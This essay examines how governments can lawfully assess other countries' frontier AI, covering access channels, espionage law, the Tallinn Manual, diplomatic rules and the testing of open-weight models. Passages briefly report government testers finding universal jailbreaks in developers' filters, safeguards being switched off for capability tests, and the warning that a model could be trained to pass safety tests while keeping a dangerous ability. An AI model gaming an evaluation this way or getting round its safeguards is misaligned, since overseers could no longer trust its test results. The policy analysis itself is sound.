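# How governments can lawfully assess another country's frontier AI

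## What governments want to know and the channels open to them

Governments assess foreign AI to learn what systems from other countries can do, how much computing power supports them, how well their developers secure them and what their owners intend to do with them. The work is recent, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has operated only since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department that appears as CAISSI in press reports from autumn 2026. By the summer of 2026 CAISI had released five reports on Chinese models, according to a former State Department official in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

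Most of the interest is in frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. How much a government can learn about another country's model without spying depends a good deal on how the developer distributes it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can run it on their own machines. A tester in London, for example, can download an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and examine it for as long as the budget lasts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's service, if at all, so the developer can watch a tester's work, limit it or cut it off.

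An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI gave a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt. The model completed the attack once. If the testers had stopped after five attempts, they would have had about an even chance of recording no success. For the American closed models in the comparison, the two institutes switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse requests, to measure maximum ability. Because a low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model, it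 is safest to read any score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that frontier training compute doubled roughly every six months over a decade. Compute on this scale needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of seeing, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace.

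### Four questions

A government assessing another country's frontier model wants to know about its capability, resources, safeguards, and use or intent. Capability is what the model could do for a skilled user, for example whether it can find a flaw in a browser and write working code to exploit it. Resources are the chips, power and staff behind the model, which affect how many copies its owner could run and how soon a stronger successor might follow. Safeguards include measures to stop users from getting dangerous help and to stop thieves from taking the weights. Use or intent covers who runs the model and for what purpose.

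*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for a domestic purpose: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It includes computing resources under capabilities. A foreign government has reason to list the two separately, since it may be able to see a data centre without having any access to the model inside.

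Evidence on one question seldom settles another. The Kimi K3 tests measured the model's hacking ability and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, but they could not show where Moonshot got its chips. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had obtained advanced chips directly and had also used clusters in Thailand. Testing the model cannot confirm or refute that claim. Intent is even harder to establish, because a model that finds software flaws is equally useful to people who repair them and people who exploit them.

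### The product and the model behind it

The model on sale may not be the best one its developer has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term "internal deployment" for a system that does real work, but only inside the organisation that built it. Such systems don't generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that released models do, and the paper concludes that regulators cannot reliably determine by themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. A foreign ministry would presumably find this even harder than a company's own regulator does. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so even a publicly known model can do more inside the company than it does for customers.

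In April 2026 the American company Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) set out the scores, which people without an invitation to use the model could not check. By November the gap between released and unreleased models seems to have grown. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and some of them want development to stop, but their account has some outside support. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities around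 the proof-checking software Lean say they have verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with a research version of Claude. The existence of stronger unreleased models therefore looks well supported, but no outsider has publicly measured how much stronger they are. A government that tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its release on 17 November, a week before these reports, would still have been testing a different system from the ones under debate.

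Companies may well continue to use AI systems that the public has not seen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would hold back their large models and sell cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The sample is small, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer, had already pointed to evidence that companies use systems internally, sometimes for a long time, before the public sees them.

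In April, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July UK AISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI compared publicly released models. If one country's companies hold back more than the other's, the gap between the AI that America and China actually have will differ from the gap between their released models.

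### Whose consent each channel needs

The public record is one channel that needs nobody's consent. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, its prospectus showed $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes, the company gave no breakdown by type of chip and no figure in gigawatts. It also redacted the total of its future commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives two press estimates, at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch, and warns that they rest on different bases. These sources give a foreign analyst a useful order-of-magnitude estimate of the company's compute, but not an inventory of it.

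Governments can also study published weights without further consent, because the developer consented by publishing them and cannot recall the copies. Before publication, access is limited or unavailable. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results four days before the planned release of the weights, and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was then hosted. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the scores for the other models. Observation from space also requires no consent, and can show a data centre's size and its power and cooling equipment.

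A government needs the developer's consent to use an account with its service or to test by invitation. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them put questions and read answers but not inspect training data, algorithms or weights. Invited testers sometimes get more access. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, five American companies let the US government's CAISI test models before release, some with reduced safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given a foreign government body, the British institute, non-public versions of the filters that guard their models.

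A developer's consent is not enough where its government controls who may receive the technology or enter the site. Export licences and inspections then depend on that government, whose position can change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Finally, under a treaty, both states consent in advance to verification, which means checking whether a party does what it has promised or declared.

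Channels that need less consent from a rival generally depend less on its goodwill, but they also reveal less. Published model weights are the major exception, because a government can examine them without further permission and in more depth than most invitations allow.

| Channel | Consent | Capability | Resources | Safeguards | Use or intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Nobody's | Developers' own scores, sometimes for withheld models; no means of checking them | Spending and some contracts; seldom chip counts or power | Published policies; not whether staff follow them | Stated purposes only |
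| Published weights | Nobody's, after release | Thorough testing of that model; nothing on unpublished ones | Size and running cost of the model; not the developer's total compute | Refusals, and how easily a user can remove them; not the developer's own security | No |
| Observation from space | Nobody's | No | Buildings, cooling, power supply; not what the chips compute | No | At most a hint, from the site |
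| Account with the service | Developer's | A lower bound, with safeguards on | No | Those on the product | No |
| Invited testing | Developer's, sometimes the host state's too | Close to the maximum, including unreleased models if the developer supplies them | What the developer chooses to tell | In depth, where the developer opens its filters | What the developer chooses to tell |
| Host's licence or inspection | Host state's, usually the developer's too | Only if the terms include testing | Chips and power at the sites visited; not at hidden ones | Physical and network security on site | Records and interviews, within the terms |
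| Treaty verification | Both states' | Agreed tests only | Number, location and energy use of declared chips | Whether systems follow declared protocols | Some declared uses; not intentions |

The column for use or intent is nearly empty, and better instruments would fill only part of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification could check whether a system serves a particular sector, such as health care or the military, but the same general-purpose model can do both civilian and military work on the same chips on the same day.

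### Lawful, lawful at home, tolerated

A channel can be "legal" in three senses. Using it can be lawful between states, meaning that it breaks no treaty or rule of customary international law that binds them. It can be lawful under the host's domestic law, meaning that it breaks no statute of the country where the developer or its facilities are. Or it can be tolerated, meaning that the observed state may dislike it, or even forbid it at home, but does not in practice treat it as a wrong by the other state.

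An activity can be lawful under international law but illegal under the host country's law, or the reverse. Suppose a foreign researcher living in the host country collects notices of electricity purchases and sends them to a ministry at home. International law does not forbid reading the notices, but the researcher could go to prison if the host's secrecy law covers that kind of record. Or suppose a regulator flies in and compels a company's engineers to answer questions. The host may have no statute against this, but international law does not let one state exercise its powers on another's territory without that state's permission, and the company's agreement does not supply it. A state can also come to tolerate an activity without any change in the law. Moscow objected to American reconnaissance satellites in the early 1960s and then let the objection drop.

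Breaking a developer's terms of service is primarily a private wrong. Sending a thousand test prompts through a truthfully registered account is ordinary use if the terms allow it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Even if the prompts were identical in both cases, the deception brings the second close to espionage, which is the secret collection of protected information by intrusion, deception or recruitment.

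### Why assess, and why refuse

Governments want to assess another country's AI partly because they fear being surprised. American specialists wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications is sincere or a cover for a programme to build artificial general intelligence, "hidden in the mountains somewhere", as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described the suspicion to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value. Overestimating a rival can also do harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for their haste in building the bomb, and it cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

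Network defenders have a more immediate need to know what foreign models can do. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai and the committee is arguing for restrictions, so both have an interest in the model seeming dangerous, but anyone can download it and check. Allies also need to know about closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders will need access to the same capabilities that justify restricting a frontier model.

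The remaining reason is to check promises. If two states agree not to build some kind of system, or to keep civilian chips out of military work, each will want evidence that the other is complying. Assessment can also reassure states where no such promise exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies, and expects that monitoring the project could assure adversaries that it ran no secret clusters. It would exclude those adversaries from the project itself because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high.

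That objection is serious because assessing a model can give the tester the very advantage being measured. A tester with generous access to a closed model can save its answers and train another model on them. A tester who finds a hole in the safeguards also learns how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues recount that when Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to their filters, the testers discovered universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across the board), which the companies used to make repairs. A rival might have kept the jailbreaks for itself. Even plain facts about resources can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it considers most acute where the location or capacity of computing sites could reveal other strategic information. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser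 under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

The assessor also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them, and Harack warns that a developer who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass while leaving the dangerous ability in place.

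## Where lawful collection ends and espionage begins

No treaty forbids states to spy on each other in peacetime. The treaties that mention spies deal with war, and mostly with how an army must treat the ones it captures. For peacetime spying, lawyers have to rely on general rules about territory, embassies and interference in other states' affairs, and they disagree about what those rules imply. No international court has decided whether such spying is lawful. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, could have done so in 1980, when it considered Iran's claim that Americans had spied from their embassy in Tehran before militants took the staff hostage. Terry (2020) recounts in *The Riddle of the Sands* that the judges found Iran had not substantiated the claim, and that spying, even if proven, would not have justified the hostage-taking.

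A government that keeps to open sources can mostly ignore the disagreement. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) defines espionage as taking confidential information from closed sources without the owner's consent or lawful authority. Information is confidential under this definition when its owner can reasonably expect privacy, for example because it sits behind a firewall. An analyst who reads a company's prospectus or downloads published weights is therefore not spying. The weights of a closed model, however, are clearly confidential.

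### Permitted, forbidden or unregulated

Lawyers who think international law permits espionage start from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which concerned a collision at sea between French and Turkish ships. The ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed, so a state may do whatever no established rule forbids. Terry attributes this view to the scholars Julius Stone and Stefan Talmon, and to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which concluded in 1991 that international law permits espionage because neither treaty nor custom outlaws it. Some who hold this view add that spying keeps the peace, since a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to panic. Terry replies that states have spied for thousands of years and fought throughout, and that bad intelligence helped to start the Iraq war in 2003. His reply doesn't show that spying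 never prevented a war, but even if spying does keep the peace, that is only a reason to want a legal right to spy and doesn't establish that one exists.

The opposite view is that espionage breaches the target's sovereignty. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, told senators this in 1960, a few weeks after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Harold Macmillan, then the British prime minister, also thought espionage was contrary to international law. The scholars Quincy Wright and Richard Falk took the same view in the 1960s, as did the Chinese government and several South American leaders after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Proponents mainly argue that an agent working on foreign soil breaks the rule against exercising state power on another state's territory without permission. The *Lotus* judgment supports their view too, because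 the court also affirmed that rule.

Some opponents of espionage also call it unlawful intervention in the target's affairs. This seems the weaker argument, because the ICJ treated coercion as essential to forbidden intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), and copying a secret does not by itself force its owner to do anything.

A third group holds that international law does not regulate espionage itself, only the methods used. In a case about East German spies, Germany's Constitutional Court called espionage "legally ambivalent" because international law does not prohibit it, yet every state may punish the spies it catches, even those who worked only from abroad. John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, advised his colleagues to accept that espionage is beyond the law and turn to other projects. Navarrete and Buchan disagree, but they too judge an operation by the legality of its parts.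 They cite the Security Council's debate on the U-2 flight, where states agreed that the flight had violated Soviet territory, while the French and Polish delegates said that international law had no rules on peacetime intelligence gathering itself.

Much of the dispute is about customary international law, in which a rule requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, a belief that the law allows or requires the practice. Nearly every state spies, but Navarrete and Buchan object that most spying is secret and therefore cannot count as practice, and that governments caught spying deny it, refuse to comment or call it a mistake. According to Terry, no accused government has ever claimed that its spying was legal. Courts have also sometimes rejected an exception for espionage. In 2008 Canada's Federal Court refused the country's security service a warrant to investigate abroad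 because the work would impinge on the territorial sovereignty of other states.

Some evidence points the other way. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), reproduces a March 2020 speech by the US Defense Department's general counsel. He said that, in the department's view, international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when it involves some physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory. He was not answering an accusation, and one country's opinion does not create customary international law, but his statement is the kind of public claim that Terry and others find missing.

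On this evidence, it seems safest to judge each method separately. Agents who collect secrets on foreign soil without permission probably breach the host's sovereignty. Satellites and listening posts on a state's own soil do not enter the other state's territory, and Navarrete and Buchan report that states widely accept both. Copying files over a network falls somewhere between these cases, which is a problem because anyone trying to steal a closed model's weights would probably use that method.

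### The Tallinn Manual

The fullest attempt to apply existing law to network operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding text written by an international group of legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. Jensen (2018), a member of the group, explains in his paper *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the experts adopted a rule only if all of them agreed, and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. More than fifty states, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, took part in meetings on the draft.

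Rule 4 reads: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." It is hard to decide which operations do so. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul describe the two tests that they and their fellow experts adopted. An operation fails the first test, territorial integrity, if it causes physical damage or leaves equipment in need of repair. It fails the second if it interferes with or takes over functions that belong to government, such as holding elections or collecting taxes.

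Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method might. The experts agreed on little else. According to Jensen, most of them thought that copying data remotely violated no rule, while a few thought a severe enough theft could. They also considered an agent who enters the target country, plugs a USB drive into a government system and leaves with the data. Most thought the agent's conduct there breached the country's sovereignty, while the rest treated espionage as an exception.

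On the majority's view, a foreign service that copies a frontier developer's weights over the internet breaks no rule of international law. The copying damages no equipment and leaves the developer with its own copy, and the test about government functions would seldom apply because the developer is a private company. If an agent of the same service walks into the data centre and copies the same file onto a drive, most of the experts would find a breach. This is a strange result for the victim, whose loss is the same either way, but it follows from rules that protect territory rather than information. The minority's idea of a theft too severe to be lawful might cover the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, but the experts set no threshold for severity.

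Governments disagree about Rule 4. In 2018 the British attorney general said that current law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, only the prohibition on intervention. The Dutch government has endorsed Rule 4 in general terms. In a 2021 statement reproduced by CCDCOE, the United States said that remote operations on computers abroad are not unlawful in themselves but could be in some circumstances.

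The classification determines how the victim may respond. A state that has suffered a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts permitted as a proportionate and temporary way to make the other state stop. If there was no breach, the victim can still take unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats or refusing visas and export licences. Rival governments already use these measures against each other, so the legal question may matter less in practice than its difficulty suggests.

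### Timor-Leste v. Australia

One case shows that spying can raise a serious claim between states even when a government does it at home and under a warrant. On 3 December 2013, Australian security agents searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who advised Timor-Leste and took documents and data. At least some of the material concerned an arbitration in which Timor-Leste alleged that Australia had spied on it while they negotiated a 2006 oil and gas treaty. HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014) puts the treaty's value at $40 billion.

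In the order that followed, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice found it plausible that a state has a right to conduct arbitration or negotiations without interference from the other side, including interference with its confidential communication with its lawyers. The court thought this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states, a principle of the UN Charter. Australia had undertaken to use the material only for national security purposes, but most of the judges still saw a risk that its contents would reach people working on the dispute. The judges voted twelve to four to order Australia to keep the material sealed and to ensure that nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case lasted. They also ordered Australia, by fifteen votes to one, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's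 communications with its lawyers.

The order is a weak precedent. The judges had to decide only whether the claimed right was plausible, and they expressly left the merits open. The parties later had the hearings adjourned to seek a settlement, as LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* reports, and the Court never gave judgment or ruled on the alleged spying of the 2000s. Even so, two governments negotiating limits on AI would have reason to leave each other's legal advice on the draft agreement alone, whatever they believed about espionage in general. The order's reasoning does not obviously extend to a developer's technical files, which have nothing to do with a state's preparation of its case.

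### The diplomat's licence

Diplomats are the main exception to the rule that officials may not collect information on foreign soil, because the host has agreed to it. Article 3(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) lists among an embassy's functions "ascertaining by all lawful means conditions and developments in the receiving State" and reporting them home. The United Nations' introduction to the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, says the central rules had by then been stable for over 200 years, and that observing and reporting had been part of embassies' basic work throughout. The companion treaty on consuls (1963) specifically mentions developments in "scientific life".

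Diplomats may gather information only by lawful means. Article 41 obliges them to respect the host's laws and not to interfere in its internal affairs, so the host can narrow what they may collect by changing its own law. If it makes the number of chips in a national data centre a state secret, an attaché who presses an engineer for the figure is no longer using lawful means. Under Article 26, the host may also close areas to diplomats for national security reasons, which could include a large computing site.

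A diplomat who collects information unlawfully keeps his immunity, so the host may not arrest or prosecute him. Under Article 9, however, the host may declare him *persona non grata* at any time without giving a reason, and his government must then recall him. In the Tehran case, the ICJ treated diplomatic law as a self-contained system with its own remedies for such abuses. States expel diplomats freely, often including people who had no part in the spying that prompted the expulsion. The United States expelled 50 Russian diplomats in March 2001 after it arrested Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Canada expelled four in 2012 after police charged a Canadian officer with spying for Russia.

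Diplomatic immunity doesn't protect the people who give diplomats information. If an AI researcher tells a science attaché something that the researcher's employer or government treats as secret, the attaché may have to leave the country, but the researcher may go to prison. Consuls have less immunity than diplomats, and visiting experts from a testing institute normally have none.

### Conferences, dialogues and interviews

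Much of what governments learn about foreign AI comes from people who are willing to talk about it. Attending a public conference and asking a speaker how a training method works requires no special permission beyond a visa that fits the purpose of the trip. The same is true of unofficial meetings between experts, which diplomats call "track two" dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Such meetings are lawful because participants choose what to disclose, but for the same reason visitors cannot use them to verify a claim, such as a scientist's statement that her laboratory lacks chips.

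A conversation with a foreign AI researcher starts to resemble espionage when the visitor hides who he works for. An intelligence officer who attends a workshop abroad posing as a university lecturer is collecting under false pretences, and the other participants have not consented to talk to his service. A visitor who uses his own name can also get into legal trouble if he asks for something the other person has promised to keep confidential. An engineer may discuss a published paper and her general opinion of the field but may not hand over unreleased test results, and a visitor who persuades her to do so may share her liability.

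Export law sets another limit. In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" may require a licence. Published information is generally exempt, so the risk arises mainly in private conversations and laboratory visits. Official interviewers do best to state their employer and purpose, keep to published work and professional judgement, and decline documents. They will learn less this way, but their sources will be able to talk to them again.

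### Where domestic law is stricter

American, British and Chinese law now punish the transfer of a private company's secrets to a foreign state, as well as the theft of military secrets.

Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person commits a crime if they steal a trade secret, obtain it by deception, copy it without authorisation or receive it knowing it was stolen, while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, one of its agents or a body it controls. Prosecutors do not have to show that any foreign company profited. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Model weights, training methods and unpublished test results would probably qualify at a careful company.

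The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, so that it covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see. An employee who has permission to open a model's test logs and sends them to a foreign ministry would therefore probably not violate this Act, but could be prosecuted under the Economic Espionage Act.

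Britain rewrote its espionage law in the National Security Act 2023. Section 1 covers information that the state restricts to protect the country's safety or interests, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Section 2 covers trade secrets obtained or disclosed without authority, either for a foreign power or to benefit one, and the maximum is 14 years. A person can be guilty under Section 2 without knowing that the conduct was unauthorised, if they ought reasonably to have known. Section 3 makes it an offence to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in its activities in the United Kingdom, even if the assistance involves no secret information.

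China's revised Counter-Espionage Law came into force on 1 July 2023. The earlier version covered state secrets and intelligence. Article 4 now adds other documents, data, materials and items "relating to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. It applies to stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing such material, even if the foreign recipient is not an intelligence service. Since 2021 Chinese criminal law has separately punished people who obtain or supply trade secrets for foreign organisations.

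Suppose a European ministry hires a consultant to estimate how many AI chips a company owns. She reads public tender notices, talks to three engineers and sends a spreadsheet home. In the United States, anyone may use the notices, but a person acting there under a foreign government's direction must generally notify the attorney general first. If she does not, she risks up to ten years in prison, even though every figure in her spreadsheet is public. Embassy staff accredited by the United States are exempt. In Britain, her reading would probably be legal if her client were an economics ministry, but compiling the same spreadsheet for an intelligence service could be a crime under Section 3. In China, an official could decide that a count of advanced chips relates to national security and interests. She would have no reliable way of finding out in advance, and she might be liable for combining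 the notices even though each was public.

This uncertainty limits what foreign governments can learn, because cautious people stop collecting well before the legal limit. It also affects the host country, since frightening away consultants and academics leaves its rivals to rely more on satellites, rumour and spies.

States do not apply these standards to themselves. The Economic Espionage Act exempts lawful activity by American government bodies, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts authorised operations by American intelligence agencies. Jensen notes that several states have laws specifically authorising certain kinds of espionage abroad. The same act can therefore be lawful in the country that orders it and a felony in the country where it is carried out.

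### Security espionage and commercial espionage

American officials have long distinguished espionage for national security, which they regard as normal, from espionage that helps companies to compete. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the second kind over computer networks. The G20's leaders adopted similar language that November. Their communiqué covers the use of information technology to steal intellectual property, trade secrets or other confidential business information with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

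These are political commitments. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that they have not become customary law, and several authors see no legal difference between economic espionage and other kinds. A UN group of government experts also left the subject out of its 2015 report on responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

For AI the distinction is hard to apply, because a private company holds the secret that a foreign government wants for strategic reasons. If an intelligence service copies the weights of a closed model so that a state laboratory can test how well the model writes exploits, the purpose is security and the G20 text does not cover it. If the service then gives the weights to a domestic developer, the text clearly does. Most real cases would probably lie between these two. The laboratory may have to borrow chips and engineers from the domestic developer to run the model,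 and those engineers would still know what they had learned about it when they returned to the company. In all these cases the victim sees only that somebody copied the weights, not how they were used.

A government's intent can also change after the theft, while it still holds the copy. It could sincerely claim a security purpose for stealing almost any frontier model, since a system that finds software flaws matters to national defence. The distinction between commercial and security purposes was easier to apply in 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, including makers of steel and solar panels, for commercial advantage. The 2015 texts also address only theft by means of information technology, so an insider who carries a drive out of the building for cash arguably falls outside them. A promise not to copy closed weights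 for any purpose would avoid the problem of intent, but the 2015 texts contain no such promise.

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let people and companies protect commercially valuable secrets from others who acquire them "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Governments must therefore offer remedies at home, but it is much less clear whether the article also restrains their spying abroad, and CCDCOE finds no international consensus that it does. It is equally uncertain whether a company could sue the spying state in its own courts or under an investment treaty. Article 39 also specifically protects data that companies must submit to regulators, but only for pharmaceutical and agricultural chemical products. An AI developer that gives test results to a foreign regulator therefore has to rely on the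 article's general rule and the regulator's own law.

### Seven cases

The table applies the three standards to seven ways a government might learn about a foreign model when it has no agreement with the host.

| Case | Between states | Under the host's law | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite image of a data centre | Lawful on the general view | Can hardly reach the satellite; may reach people in the country who help to interpret the image | Yes |
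| A published paper | Lawful | Almost always lawful to read; compiling data for a foreign state can be risky | Yes |
| A diplomat's interview | Lawful if the means are lawful | The diplomat has immunity; the researcher does not | Yes, until the host chooses to expel |
| An unprompted whistleblower | Probably lawful to listen outside the host's territory | Often a crime for the employee, and sometimes for the recipient | Partly |
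| A paid insider | Probably a breach of sovereignty when the insider acts on instructions in the host country | A serious crime | No |
| An account under a false identity | Probably no breach | Depends on the deception and on what the account reaches | Unsettled |
| A network intrusion | Disputed; no breach for most Tallinn experts if it only copies data | A crime | No, though victims seldom plead international law |

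A whistleblower differs from a paid insider in who initiated the disclosure, though both may take the same document. Suppose an employee of a closed developer decides on her own that an unreleased model is dangerous and sends test results to a foreign safety institute. The institute's government has sent nobody onto the host's territory and has given no instructions, so it is hard to identify a rule of international law that it has broken by reading them. If the institute then asks her for the training logs, she begins to act on its behalf. Payment makes that relationship easier to prove but isn't necessary to create it. She then resembles the agent with the USB drive, and the commentary to Rule 4 covers both a state's own officials and other people whose conduct the law attributes to the state.

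An employee who sends her company's confidential documents to a foreign government's AI institute has little legal protection. American trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. Neither protection covers disclosures to a foreign government. An institute that receives such documents would do better to return them, or to tell her which authorities in her own country could lawfully receive them, unless the danger is so urgent that it is willing to risk a diplomatic dispute. If she goes to a newspaper instead, she may break her contract and perhaps the law, but a foreign ministry can read the published article as any member of the public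 can.

Using the false account is espionage under one of the two definitions, but probably not under the other. The Tallinn definition covers any clandestine or deceptive use of cyber capabilities to gather information, which includes subscribing to a chatbot under an invented name. The definition that Navarrete and Buchan use requires confidential information, and the answers that a service gives to every paying customer hardly qualify. Either way, the tester damages nothing and takes over no government function, so a breach of international law seems unlikely. Under domestic law, inventing a name may only be a breach of the terms of service. Returning under a new identity after the company has expressly barred him is closer to unauthorised access, and using a stolen identity or payment card is ordinary fraud. The legal risk also depends on what he does with the answers, and using them for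 distillation in particular increases it.

Network intrusion is a crime in almost every country with a modern computer law, including countries that practise it abroad. States that discover an intrusion indict the hackers, expel diplomats and protest, usually without citing a rule of international law that the other side has broken. Schmitt and Vihul point out that the intruder faces no legal or political consequences as long as the target remains unaware. A government would learn more about a closed model from an undetected intrusion than from any lawful method available without the developer's consent. But it could not publish the results or show them to allies without revealing how it got them, and a developer that learned of the intrusion would have every reason to refuse the government's testers.

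## Testing foreign models that can be downloaded or bought

A lawful assessment usually starts with what a developer has published about its own model. Technical reports describe how the developer built the model and how it scored on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. System cards, which the large American companies issue with most new models, cover safety tests and known weaknesses. Listed companies also publish accounts. Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, after three years of doubling annually.

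Some governments also keep registries of AI services. In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which publishes lists of the services and their providers. The lists don't show how well a model performs or how much compute went into it. Companies do not have to file models they use only internally.

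A model that anyone can download may still have little public documentation. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lists both the size of the training data and the collection method as undisclosed.

### How far developers' claims can be checked

Developers' published scores seem to be mostly accurate, but developers choose which ones to publish. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's reported benchmarks and two of Z.ai's, and reproduced the results. The models did less well on tests that the developers had not picked. By DeepSeek's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI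 built.

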